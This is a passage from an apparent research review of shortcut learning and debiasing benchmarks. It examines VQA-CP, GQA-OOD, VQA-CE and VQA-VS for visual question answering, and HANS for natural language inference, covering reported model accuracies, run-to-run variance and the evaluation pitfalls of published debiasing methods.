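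The human maps did have some effect on grounding. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as badly grounded if the region that most influenced it was not among the three most relevant. By this measure, HINT and SCR did better with the right regions than with the wrong ones, but 70.24% of HINT's correct answers and 80.22% of SCR's were still badly grounded.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, responded that such experiments give grounding methods too little visual information. Networks like UpDn receive a list of detected objects, and the detector often misses or misnames the relevant one. On GQA-CP-large, a dataset split on the same principle as VQA-CP, only 26% of the shifted test questions came with all the visual information they needed. Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training data and tested on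 questions whose information was complete. The VisFIS method then raised UpDn's accuracy from 62.54% to 68.84%, compared with a rise from 55.92% to 57.60% under the usual training. HINT and SCR gained less than two points even with the corrected data. Grounding supervision can therefore help when the network can see the relevant object, but this does not restore the earlier explanation of the VQA-CP results, where wrong regions worked equally well.

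A high VQA-CP score doesn't require good grounding. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, checked whether a model's answers depended on the objects relevant to the question. On the VQA-CP v2 questions with suitable annotations, a plain UpDn model answered 14.16% correctly with good grounding and 36.15% correctly with bad grounding. If correct answers required using the relevant objects, the second figure would be close to zero.

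### Do the proposed repairs work?

Teney and colleagues wanted to keep using VQA-CP. They recommended holding out 8,000 training examples and scoring the same trained model on these and on the test set. They also advised concentrating on questions in the "other" category, tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method, showing that a regulariser's effect grows with its weight, and averaging small gains over several runs.

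The held-out examples show the cost of inverting the prior at once, as the table of baselines shows. Restricting the analysis to "other" questions shrinks the gains. Teney and colleagues gave results for three published methods, all by Teney and co-authors, with training and testing on "other" questions alone:

| Method | Held-out, base → method | Test, base → method |
|---|---|---|
| Actively seeking | 45.46% → 46.79% | 31.09% → 34.25% |
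| Gradient supervision | 54.74% → 56.10% | 43.33% → 44.70% |
| Unshuffling | 54.74% → 53.98% | 43.33% → 48.06% |
| Random images, λ = 4 | 59.14% → 56.89% | 45.96% → 47.95% |

Two methods improved both scores, which an inverted prior could not do. The gains are between one and five points, much smaller than the ten or twenty that papers reported for the whole test set. The advice on baselines matters as much as any of the methods, since the plain UpDn in the last row scored higher than gradient supervision did even after its improvement.

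The problem of how to choose a model remains. Researchers can use held-out training data to measure the loss of in-distribution accuracy, but not to determine which setting will do best after a shift. They also still know how the split was built. Later benchmarks left the training data unchanged in an attempt to address both problems.

### Three later benchmarks

GQA-OOD, from Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, tests models on answers that are rare in their context. It builds on GQA, a dataset of real photographs with automatically generated questions, which come in narrow groups such as questions about the colour of roses. Kervadec and colleagues first measured how uneven the answers in each group are:

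evenness = entropy of the group's answers ÷ log(number of different answers)

They kept groups of questions whose answers had an evenness below 0.9. In each group, "tail" answers occur at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer, and the rest are "head" answers. Suppose 100 questions about roses have the answers red (70), white (20), blue (6) and yellow (4). The evenness is 0.63, so the group stays. The average count is 25 and the cut-off is 30, so white, blue and yellow are tail answers.

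The final test has 1,733 head and 1,063 tail questions, and there is a validation set with the same kind of shift. The training set is GQA's own. A network can't benefit from reversing the prior, because the test also includes the head questions.

Kervadec and colleagues checked that tail accuracy responds to bias by training UpDn on both the balanced version of GQA and the original, more biased one. Overall accuracy differed by about one point (60.7% and 59.8%), tail accuracy by 3.5 points, and accuracy on the rarest answers by more than six. Poor recognition also causes some of the usual gap between rare and common answers, since a model given the true objects instead of detected ones did about equally well on both.

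Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, looked for shortcuts that combine question words with objects in the image. They listed the question words, detected objects and answer for every VQA v2 training example, then searched for combinations that predict an answer. For example, when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, the answer is "tennis" in 98% of the 667 matching training examples. They found about 1.12 million such rules, around 90% of which used both words and objects.

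The VQA-CE benchmark consists of the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. One question is about what kind of sports field is in the background of a picture with a racket in it, and the answer is soccer. Models trained on VQA v2 can be tested on VQA-CE without retraining. UpDn's accuracy fell from 63.52% on the full validation set to 33.91% on VQA-CE. Not all of that fall is due to shortcuts, since questions that every simple rule gets wrong are likely to be harder in other ways too.

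VQA-VS covers more kinds of cue. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, merged the VQA v2 training and validation data and split them at random into 70% for training, 5% for validation and 25% for an in-distribution test. They drew nine shifted test sets from that 25%, each targeting one cue: the question type, a keyword, an object, or a combination of these. They chose each question's keyword by mutual information, which is high when a word and an answer occur together more often than chance. They then selected rare answers much as GQA-OOD does. The nine cues are not fully independent, and the set of object labels is small.

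The next table shows how much each debiasing method changed its base network's accuracy, in percentage points. The base network is UpDn, except for RUBi on VQA-VS, where it is S-MRL. The VQA-VS column gives the mean over the nine test sets.

| Method | VQA-CP v2 | GQA-OOD tail | VQA-CE | VQA-VS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | +4.5 | −6.4 | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | +12.3 | −9.9 | +0.4 | −1.0 |
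| Learned-Mixin +H with CSS | +19.2 | – | +0.5 | – |
| Random images | +15.6 | – | +0.5 | – |
| SSL | +16.0 | – | – | −1.2 |

(SSL, a self-supervised method, also trains on mismatched images. On GQA-OOD, Kervadec and colleagues ran Learned-Mixin without its entropy term because it did better that way.)

The gains on VQA-CP did not carry over to the counterexamples in VQA-CE. CSS added 19 points on VQA-CP but only half a point on the counterexamples, and its accuracy on the easier VQA v2 questions fell by almost 15 points. Teney and colleagues designed the random-image regulariser as a warning, but it scored higher on VQA-CE than any other debiasing method.

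RUBi and Learned-Mixin target question priors, so testing them on shortcuts that involve objects may be unfair. VQA-VS allows a closer comparison because one of its nine test sets targets the question type, as VQA-CP does. Si and colleagues found that Learned-Mixin +H raised UpDn's score from 32.43% to 33.36% on this set, compared with 41.57% to 52.01% on VQA-CP. SSL and RUBi lowered the score on the VQA-VS set. Even for the same cue, almost all of the advantage disappeared when the training answers kept their natural proportions.

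Strengthening a method's intervention can also raise its VQA-CP score while lowering its accuracy on other tests. LPF reduces the influence of examples with common answers, and a setting controls how strongly it does this. When Si and colleagues raised that setting from 1 to 5, accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 52.07% to 55.67%, but the mean on VQA-VS fell from 45.03% to 43.31% and in-distribution accuracy fell by eight points.

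Si and colleagues also measured the effect of model selection. SSL beat plain UpDn by 0.24 points when they chose the final model on the shifted test sets, but was 1.18 points worse when they chose it on in-distribution validation data. Selecting on a validation set with the same kind of shift as the test set, such as the one in GQA-OOD, gave nearly the same result as selecting on the test set. They therefore reject using such a validation set, since nobody has that data for an unknown shift.

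Pre-training helped more consistently. LXMERT, a network pre-trained on millions of image-text pairs, averaged 53.70% on VQA-VS, against 46.80% for UpDn, and also led on GQA-OOD's tail questions. SSL scored higher than LXMERT on VQA-CP, 57.59% against 47.19%, but did worse on all nine of the other tests.

### VQA-CP in papers from 2025 and 2026

Researchers continued to report VQA-CP results in the old way. Peng and Wei (2025), in *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation*, trained UpDn to imitate the answer probabilities of an already debiased model and reached 62.86% on VQA-CP v2. They took their in-distribution score from VQA v2, reported a single figure for each result, and chose the settings with the best overall accuracy on VQA-CP v2. Yes/no accuracy rose from 43.22% to 89.18%, and accuracy on "other" questions rose from 48.27% to 50.98%.

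Peng and Wei also applied the method to LXMERT and reached 71.33%, with 69.62% on "other" questions. An inverted prior can't produce the score on "other" questions, but pre-training might have contributed to it if it included questions from the VQA-CP test set. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz repeated LXMERT's pre-training for each split to preserve the intended distributions. Their plain LXMERT scored 42.24% on the annotated VQA-CP questions, less than a point above UpDn. Peng and Wei's plain LXMERT scored 46.23% on the full test set.

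*Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* reports 60.23% accuracy, about 20 points above UpDn. Weighted by their share of the test set, yes/no and number questions account for more than four-fifths of that gain. The in-distribution results again come from VQA v1 and v2, and the comparison lists the random-image regulariser as an ordinary competitor. *QIRL* (2025) also tests on VQA-CP v2 and uses the VQA v2 validation set for its in-distribution results. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* still describes VQA-CP as a measure of visual grounding and cites HINT as a method that encourages it, but omits the finding that random regions work equally well.

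*FRAMES-VQA* (2025) comes closer to following the advice that a benchmark should cover several kinds of shift. It uses the VQA-CP and VQA-CE test questions as two of many test sets, alongside rephrased questions and edited images. VQA-CP is an awkward choice because its test questions come from the merged VQA v2 training and validation data, so a model fine-tuned on the VQA v2 training set will already have seen many of them with their answers.

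Two papers cite VQA-CP only as background. *VTK-Bench* (2026) points to newer tests of language priors, including VLind-Bench, which checks a model's common-sense knowledge and perception before testing for bias. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) compares a model's scores when it receives only the answer choices, only the question, only the image, or all of them together. This measures how much the image contributes without changing the training data.

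## HANS: sentence pairs that test reliance on word overlap

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) by generating 30,000 new sentence pairs for testing, leaving the training data unchanged. The task, natural language inference (NLI), is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by noticing that the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. But relying on word overlap also gives "yes" when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which doesn't imply the hypothesis.

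The models had trained on MultiNLI (MNLI), a collection of sentence pairs that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They showed crowd workers a sentence from a source such as a travel guide, a government report or a phone call, and asked them to write three more: one definitely correct given the first (entailment), one that might be correct (neutral) and one definitely incorrect (contradiction). The resulting training set has 392,702 pairs.

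Workers may have saved effort by recycling the premise's words for the sentence that had to be true, as Min, McCoy and colleagues suggest in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020). SNLI, an older collection made in much the same way from image captions, has a related bias. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, looked at the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the most shared words and found that only 8.5% were contradictions, against a third of all pairs. (Another 40.7% were neutral, so in SNLI overlap is better at ruling out contradiction than at establishing entailment.)

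### Three heuristics and the MNLI pairs that support them

McCoy and colleagues proposed three rules of thumb, or heuristics, that a model might learn from such data. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken run of its words. Under the constituent heuristic, it entails any of its constituents, the phrases and clauses that form units in its grammatical structure.

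| Heuristic | Works | Fails | MNLI pairs for | MNLI pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
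| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, so the counts for overlap include the other two. Where the overlap heuristic applies in MNLI, it is right 89% of the time, and the other two are right about 95% of the time. But the pairs in the first row make up only 0.6% of the training set. A network would gain almost nothing from learning the exact overlap heuristic, so it more likely learns something broader, such as treating shared words as a sign of entailment.

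Of the 261 counterexamples, 133 are weak evidence against the word-overlap shortcut because the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first. McCoy and Linzen (2018) had seen this in a pilot study, *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*. They wrote 88 pairs such as "The Knights believed the story was awful" and "The Knights believed the story". Five recurrent networks got between 3% and 24% of them right, mostly pairs with a negation word in the premise. When McCoy and Linzen removed the negation words, no network scored above 3%.

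In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 counterexamples to the overlap heuristic in MNLI rather than 261, presumably because they matched words more loosely. Both counts are less than 0.2% of the training set.

### Thirty templates, half with each answer

HANS has ten templates for each heuristic. In five the heuristic gives the right answer and in five the wrong one. One of the subsequence templates is

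The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]. → The [noun 2] [verb].

Filling the slots gives the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran", which does not follow from it. McCoy and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in all. To keep the heuristics separate, they made sure that the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of the premise's words in the overlap pairs, and never a constituent of the premise in the subsequence pairs.

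McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, such as "doctors", "lawyers", "visited" and "saw", so that a model could not reject a hypothesis as absurd without looking at the premise. If a premise about a student reading a book were paired with the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis on its own.

The rule that verbs must appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each frame is meant to keep the test fair. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but it would be unreasonable to expect a model to know this if its training data only contained "believed" with a simple object, as in "I believed the man".

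HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, where MNLI has three, because the choice between neutral and contradiction is unclear for many HANS pairs. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor might also have helped the judge, which makes the reversed sentence neutral. But a listener would normally take the reversed sentence to be false, which would make it a contradiction. McCoy and colleagues took each model's highest-scoring MNLI label and counted neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Neither adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities together first nor merging the two labels before training made much difference.

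The merger biases random guessing towards non-entailment. A model that picked among the three labels at random would be right on a third of the entailed pairs and two-thirds of the others. The tested models were strongly biased towards entailment instead.

### What the four models scored

McCoy and colleagues chose four models that represent sentences in different ways. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two sentences and ignores word order. ESIM processes each sentence in sequence, and SPINN combines phrases according to a parse tree. BERT, the strongest of the four on MNLI, is a transformer pretrained on a large body of text.

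| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The models answer "entailment" for almost every pair in HANS, as a model using the heuristics would. This is clear from their accuracy on each label, but not from their overall accuracy of 50% to 55%, which is close to what guessing would produce.

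The hard half by itself would also be a poor test, because a model could get full marks by always answering "non-entailment". *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) turns the comparison of the two halves into a score:

HEUR = accuracy where the heuristic is right − accuracy where it is wrong

BERT is more accurate on pairs where the first sentence entails the second than on pairs where it doesn't, by 79 percentage points for lexical overlap, 95 for subsequences and 82 for constituents. This gap would be zero for a model that guessed at random and for one that answered every pair correctly.

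Despite the balance, a model that answered "entailment" to every sentence pair would produce the same table, because every HANS pair has complete or near-complete overlap. The MNLI scores rule this out, since a constant answer gets only about a third of MNLI right, but the models could still be answering "entailment" whenever sentences are unfamiliar. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) points out that HANS sentences are much shorter than typical training sentences, and that the two sentences in a pair share far more words.

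BERT's errors are uneven across the templates. Several types of premise occur in both halves of HANS, which makes it possible to check whether BERT tells the two apart:

| Premise contains | Right when entailed | Right when not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| A conjunction ("the scientists and the actors") | 77% | 39% |
| A prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 100% | 25% |
| A passive ("were helped by") | 100% | 0% |
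| A clause after "because" (entailed) or "unless" (not) | 100% | 50% |
| A clause after "remembered" (entailed) or "said" (not) | 99% | 22% |
| "Certainly" (entailed) or "probably" (not) | 100% | 8% |

BERT answered "non-entailment" to 39% of the conjunction pairs where that was correct, but also to 23% of those where it was wrong. Its 50% on "unless" is better evidence of understanding, because it never wrongly answered "non-entailment" to the pairs with "because". It scored 0% on plain subject-object swaps, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It also scored 0% on the main clause of a conditional, concluding from "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" that the lawyer danced.

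SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent cases, perhaps because its input already marks which words belong together. It did slightly worse on the constituent cases where the correct label was entailment, which is consistent with relying less on the heuristic.

The basic result has held up. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a standard BERT reaches 52.4% accuracy overall and 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, though the second figure varies widely between runs.

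### Is the test too hard, or too strange?

The models' failure on HANS would mean little if people couldn't do it either. McCoy and colleagues gave 200 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers 57 HANS pairs each, plus ten trivial pairs to check attention. They excluded the 105 workers who got any trivial pair wrong, and the remaining 95 averaged 76%. Three linguists who hadn't heard of the project averaged 97%, so the labels are defensible, but the sentences take some care to read.

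McCoy and colleagues compare the 76% human score on HANS with a 92% human score on MNLI from Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), but the two scores were measured differently. Nangia and Bowman took the majority vote of five workers, on a different platform, after each had practised on 20 examples. When Williams and colleagues had workers relabel MNLI's test pairs, an individual's label matched the majority in 88.7% of cases, which is slightly inflated because the majority includes the individual's own vote. HANS is harder than MNLI for people, but by somewhat less than the 16-point gap suggests.

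The crowd workers scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on the others, while BERT averaged 97% and 12%. This difference in the kind of error matters more than the number of errors, because it shows that people did not generally accept a hypothesis just because it reused the premise's words. Particular templates may still mislead them. McCoy and colleagues mention an older reading experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin.

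Another worry is that HANS tests rare grammar rather than reliance on word overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports that models fine-tuned on MNLI reach 56.2% accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs, but 93.6% on non-entailed MNLI pairs whose premise contains more than 80% of the hypothesis's words. Passives and adverbs like "probably" are rare in MNLI, so they could explain some of the drop on HANS.

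Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, provide a useful check, because they used sentences written by people. They sorted SNLI pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, and tested a BERT trained on MNLI:

| Share of hypothesis words found in the premise | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
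| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| Above 0% but under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |

Ordinary sentences with complete overlap give nearly the same pattern as HANS, so strange templates can't be the main cause. Rajaee and colleagues warn, however, that SNLI's labels are noisier in rare groups like this one. The second row probably also explains most of the 93.6%. People usually contradict a sentence by using a new word, and one new word is enough for BERT to do well.

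The same table suggests that HANS covers less than is usually assumed. It measures a bias towards "entailment" that appears only when word overlap is complete. When the sentences share few words, BERT is biased towards "non-entailment" instead, and HANS contains no pairs that would reveal this.

### Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data

McCoy and colleagues then retrained all four models on MNLI plus 30,000 pairs from the same thirty templates, without including any pairs from the test. BERT now scored 100% in all six parts of HANS, ESIM at least 99% and SPINN at least 90%. BERT's accuracy on MNLI barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

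DA scored 26% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, as one might expect of a model that ignores word order, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. More surprisingly, it scored 100% on the non-entailed constituent pairs and 96% on the entailed ones. In these templates, single words such as "unless" and "probably" signal non-entailment, while "because" and "certainly" signal entailment, and DA can learn these words without learning any grammar. A perfect score after this kind of training is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned sentence structure.

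By the reasoning behind Liu and colleagues' inoculation experiments, extra training that closes the gap points to missing data rather than an incapable model. But they closed a gap with 100 examples, and 30,000 examples from thirty templates leave plenty of room for memorising. So McCoy and colleagues ran five more rounds, each time leaving six of the thirty types out of the extra training data and testing on those six. These are some of BERT's results:

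| Type left out | Correct answer | MNLI only | With the other HANS types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | Non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase (overlap) | Non-entailment | 25% | 97% |
| Clause after "unless" | Non-entailment | 50% | 100% |
| Clause after "because" | Entailment | 100% | 3% |
| Conjunction (overlap) | Non-entailment | 39% | 8% |
| Passive | Non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
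| Passive | Entailment | 100% | 0% |

The most encouraging result is that BERT solved all the subject-object swaps without training on any. The results on passives were the least encouraging. BERT rejected every entailed passive when the extra data included only non-entailed ones, and accepted every non-entailed passive when the data included only entailed ones. It had apparently replaced "shared words mean entailment" with a new shortcut about passives. Similarly, it now rejected nearly all the clauses after "because" and "unless", although the extra data included no examples of either type.

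Averaged over all thirty types, BERT's accuracy on left-out non-entailed pairs rose from 12% to 56%, but its accuracy on left-out entailed pairs fell from 98% to 73%. Overall accuracy rose from 55% to 64%. There was real transfer, but much of the gain on non-entailed pairs came from BERT answering "non-entailment" more often.

The test on outside data avoids that problem. It uses comparisons built by Dasgupta and colleagues, in which reordering the same words changes the answer. For example, "The woman is more cheerful than the man" contradicts "The man is more cheerful than the woman". HANS contains no comparisons, and its vocabulary is different. When HANS-like pairs were added to the training data, BERT's accuracy on the short non-entailed comparisons rose from 28% to 73%, and it still got 100% of the entailed ones right. On longer sentences, accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%. McCoy and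 colleagues suspect that the extra training helps less there because most HANS sentences are short.

HANS is also easier to learn than some other tests of word order. Tu and colleagues trained several models on about 12,000 HANS pairs and, separately, on as many pairs from PAWS, which asks whether two questions with the same words in a different order mean the same thing. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are on average more than twice as long. A HANS score is therefore most informative when the model has not been trained on HANS or anything built like it. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), which tests versions of the LLaMA and Qwen language models, uses HANS only for diagnosis, not to choose models.

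### Training data or architecture?

McCoy and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to MNLI. An earlier study had found that the same version of BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subject from object. Yet after training on MNLI, it scored 0% on subject-object swaps. A fairly small amount of further training seems unlikely to have erased that knowledge. More probably, nothing in MNLI made clear that the knowledge mattered.

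Min and colleagues tested this by adding examples to the training set. If BERT already represents grammar and only fails to use it, a few examples of one construction should help with others. If BERT doesn't represent the grammar, it should need many examples of each construction. They took sentences from MNLI, swapped subject and object ("This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection"), and added up to 1,215 such pairs.

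After Min and colleagues added pairs to BERT's training data, its accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS rose from 28% to 73%, with no loss on MNLI. The 28% is an average over 100 training runs; McCoy and colleagues' BERT had scored 16%. Accuracy also rose on constructions that the added pairs didn't contain, from 41% to 89% on premises with prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% on those with relative clauses. Pairs with shuffled words and random labels didn't help, so the grammar of the examples mattered. BERT still reached only 13% on passives, and Min and colleagues allow that it may lack the knowledge needed for them.

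Tu and colleagues instead removed counterexamples from MNLI, starting with the non-entailed pairs that had the most word overlap. After a cut of 6.4%, most pre-trained models scored near chance on HANS, no better than models without pre-training. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. This suggests that pre-training lets a model learn a lot from a few counterexamples but does not remove the need for them.

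Rajaee and colleagues tested when the bias appears. They first tested BERT without any NLI training by having it fill in "yes", "maybe" or "no" between the two sentences. It scored 57.5% on entailed HANS pairs and 53.1% on non-entailed ones, so there was hardly any bias. After training on just 32 examples, the scores were 98.3% and 3.3%. Balancing the training examples by overlap reduced the bias, but unevenly. With 512 examples per label, the scores were still 86.8% and 15.8%.

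This result is less favourable to BERT than it appears. The untrained BERT got only 42% on MNLI, so it may have shown no bias because it could barely do the task. BERT then learned a rule about overlap from only 32 examples, which contain very little statistical evidence for one. This suggests that shared words are an especially easy feature for BERT to learn, and that the bias comes from the model as much as from MNLI.

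Architecture may also explain some of the difference between models. SPINN, DA and ESIM were trained on the same data, and SPINN did better by a few points on two of the three heuristics. BERT's lead on the overlap pairs is harder to interpret, because BERT differs from the others in both its design and the amount of text it was trained on.

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that failing a test can count against a model only if the model's training data was enough to learn what the test requires. For tasks that combine parts step by step, this means the training data must show each operation acting on every possible input. To learn to evaluate simple logical formulas, for example, a model must see "not" applied to both true and false, and "implies" applied to all four combinations of the two. Nobody has shown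 that MNLI meets a standard like this for the grammar in HANS.

Geiger and colleagues then built artificial inference data that does meet the standard, but the usual networks still failed to generalise as required. Only networks designed to line up the two sentences and combine them piece by piece did well, and they still made some mistakes.

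## What a HANS score says about a debiasing method or a newer language model

Retraining the same model on the same data can change its HANS score a great deal. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set of 9,815 held-out pairs, but accuracy on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

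| Non-entailed HANS pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| – subject-object swap | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| – prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| – passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
| Subsequence, all | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
| Constituent, all | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |

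The BERT in the original HANS paper scored 16% on the overlap pairs and 0% on the swaps, and that 0% is the bottom of the range across the 100 runs. The paper's main finding still holds, since even the best of those runs barely beat chance on the overlap pairs, and all of them did badly on the other two heuristics.

MNLI accuracy hardly reflects these differences because MNLI contains so few counterexamples to the overlap heuristic. If they are as rare in the development set as in the training set, the development set contains about seven, and a model that got all seven wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point.

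### How large a gain luck can produce

Suppose a new debiasing method has no effect at all, and its inventors compare it with standard training on the non-entailed overlap pairs. Single runs have a standard deviation of 12 points, so the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard deviation of 12 × √(2/n). If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the useless method will often appear to help:

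| Runs of each method | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that the useless method leads by 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 points | 28% |
| 5 | 7.6 points | 9% |
| 20 | 3.8 points | 0.4% |

Reporting the best run is even worse, because the best of five runs will on average score about 14 points above the mean. The same BERT would then appear to score 42% instead of 28%.

The overall HANS score varies less than the score on non-entailed overlap pairs because those pairs make up only a sixth of it. A 12-point change in their score moves the overall score by two points. But published gains in the overall score are also smaller, often between two and eight points.

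### Runs that ignore word order and runs that use syntax

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for structure in this variation using the same 100 models. They took two trained models, A and B, and mixed their weights:

mixed weights = α × (weights of A) + (1 − α) × (weights of B)

They then moved α from 0 to 1 and measured the loss on MNLI at each step. The loss stayed low throughout when both runs were among the five best on the overlap pairs or both were among the five worst, but it rose in the middle between a good run and a bad one.

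Juneja and colleagues grouped all the runs by the height of these ridges, without using any HANS data, and found two clusters. Models in the larger cluster use sentence structure, while those in the smaller one behave more like a bag of words, which ignores word order. The larger cluster does better on the overlap pairs, but models that do well on the constituent pairs tend to belong to the smaller one. The constituent shortcut is to assume that a clause within a sentence must be true, and a model can only do that if it recognises the clause.

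*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes dividing the runs by cluster as essentially equivalent to dividing them by HANS score. That claim is stronger than the original result, in which cluster membership explains only part of the spread and models near the boundary show intermediate behaviour.

A debiasing method can raise the average HANS score by improving every run, or by moving more runs into the higher-scoring cluster without producing a better model than standard training sometimes does. Readers need the scores of the individual runs to distinguish these cases.

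### Debiasing methods on HANS

Clark and colleagues tested their methods on HANS as well as VQA-CP. Their bias-only model, the weak model that captures the shortcut, used features such as the share of the hypothesis's words found in the premise, whether all of them occur there, and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. The last two are close to the rules that HANS penalises. The results therefore show what a method can do when its designer already knows the shortcut.

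They also tried plain reweighting, which gives each training example a weight of one minus the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct label. If word overlap leads that model to give the correct label a probability of 90%, the example counts a tenth as much as one where the probability is zero.

| BERT trained with | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.4% | 84.2% |
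| Reweighting | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| Bias product | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| Learned-Mixin | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 66.2% | 84.0% |

Reweighting, the simplest method, did best on HANS. The order was the reverse on VQA-CP, where Learned-Mixin +H gained about 13 points and reweighting gained less than one. Clark and colleagues noticed high variance between BERT runs and suspected that their more complex methods added to it. They again used the test set to choose the strength of the entropy term. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) avoids this by reusing the settings from MNLI-Hard, a set of MNLI pairs that a classifier cannot solve from the hypothesis alone, on HANS.

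Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, asked whether such methods improve language understanding or simply bias models in another direction. Reweighting and its relatives give a model little reason to learn from examples that the shortcut solves, so it effectively trains on less data. Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every example but asks for less certainty on the easy ones. A "teacher" BERT first learns the task in the standard way and gives each label a probability p. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability β, the new training target for each label is

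target = p^(1−β) ÷ (sum of p^(1−β) over all labels)

If the teacher gives the three labels 90%, 5% and 5%, the targets keep those values when β is 0. When word overlap nearly gives the answer away, so that β is 0.8, the targets become about 47%, 26% and 26%. A new BERT then learns to reproduce the targets.

Utama and colleagues trained every model five times. HANS accuracy averaged 61.1% for standard BERT, 64.9% for Learned-Mixin, 69.2% for the bias product (which they call product of experts) and 69.1% for confidence regularisation. The last two gains, of about eight points each, are unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard deviations were between 1.1 and 2.6 points. On the MNLI test set, the bias product lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and confidence regularisation did not lower it.

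Part of that gain did not depend on knowing the shortcut. When Utama and colleagues left out β and trained the new BERT on the teacher's unchanged probabilities, HANS accuracy still rose to 64.4%, a gain about two-fifths as large as the full method's. As with the attention maps for VQA-CP, an improvement from regularisation can be mistaken for an effect of the intended mechanism.

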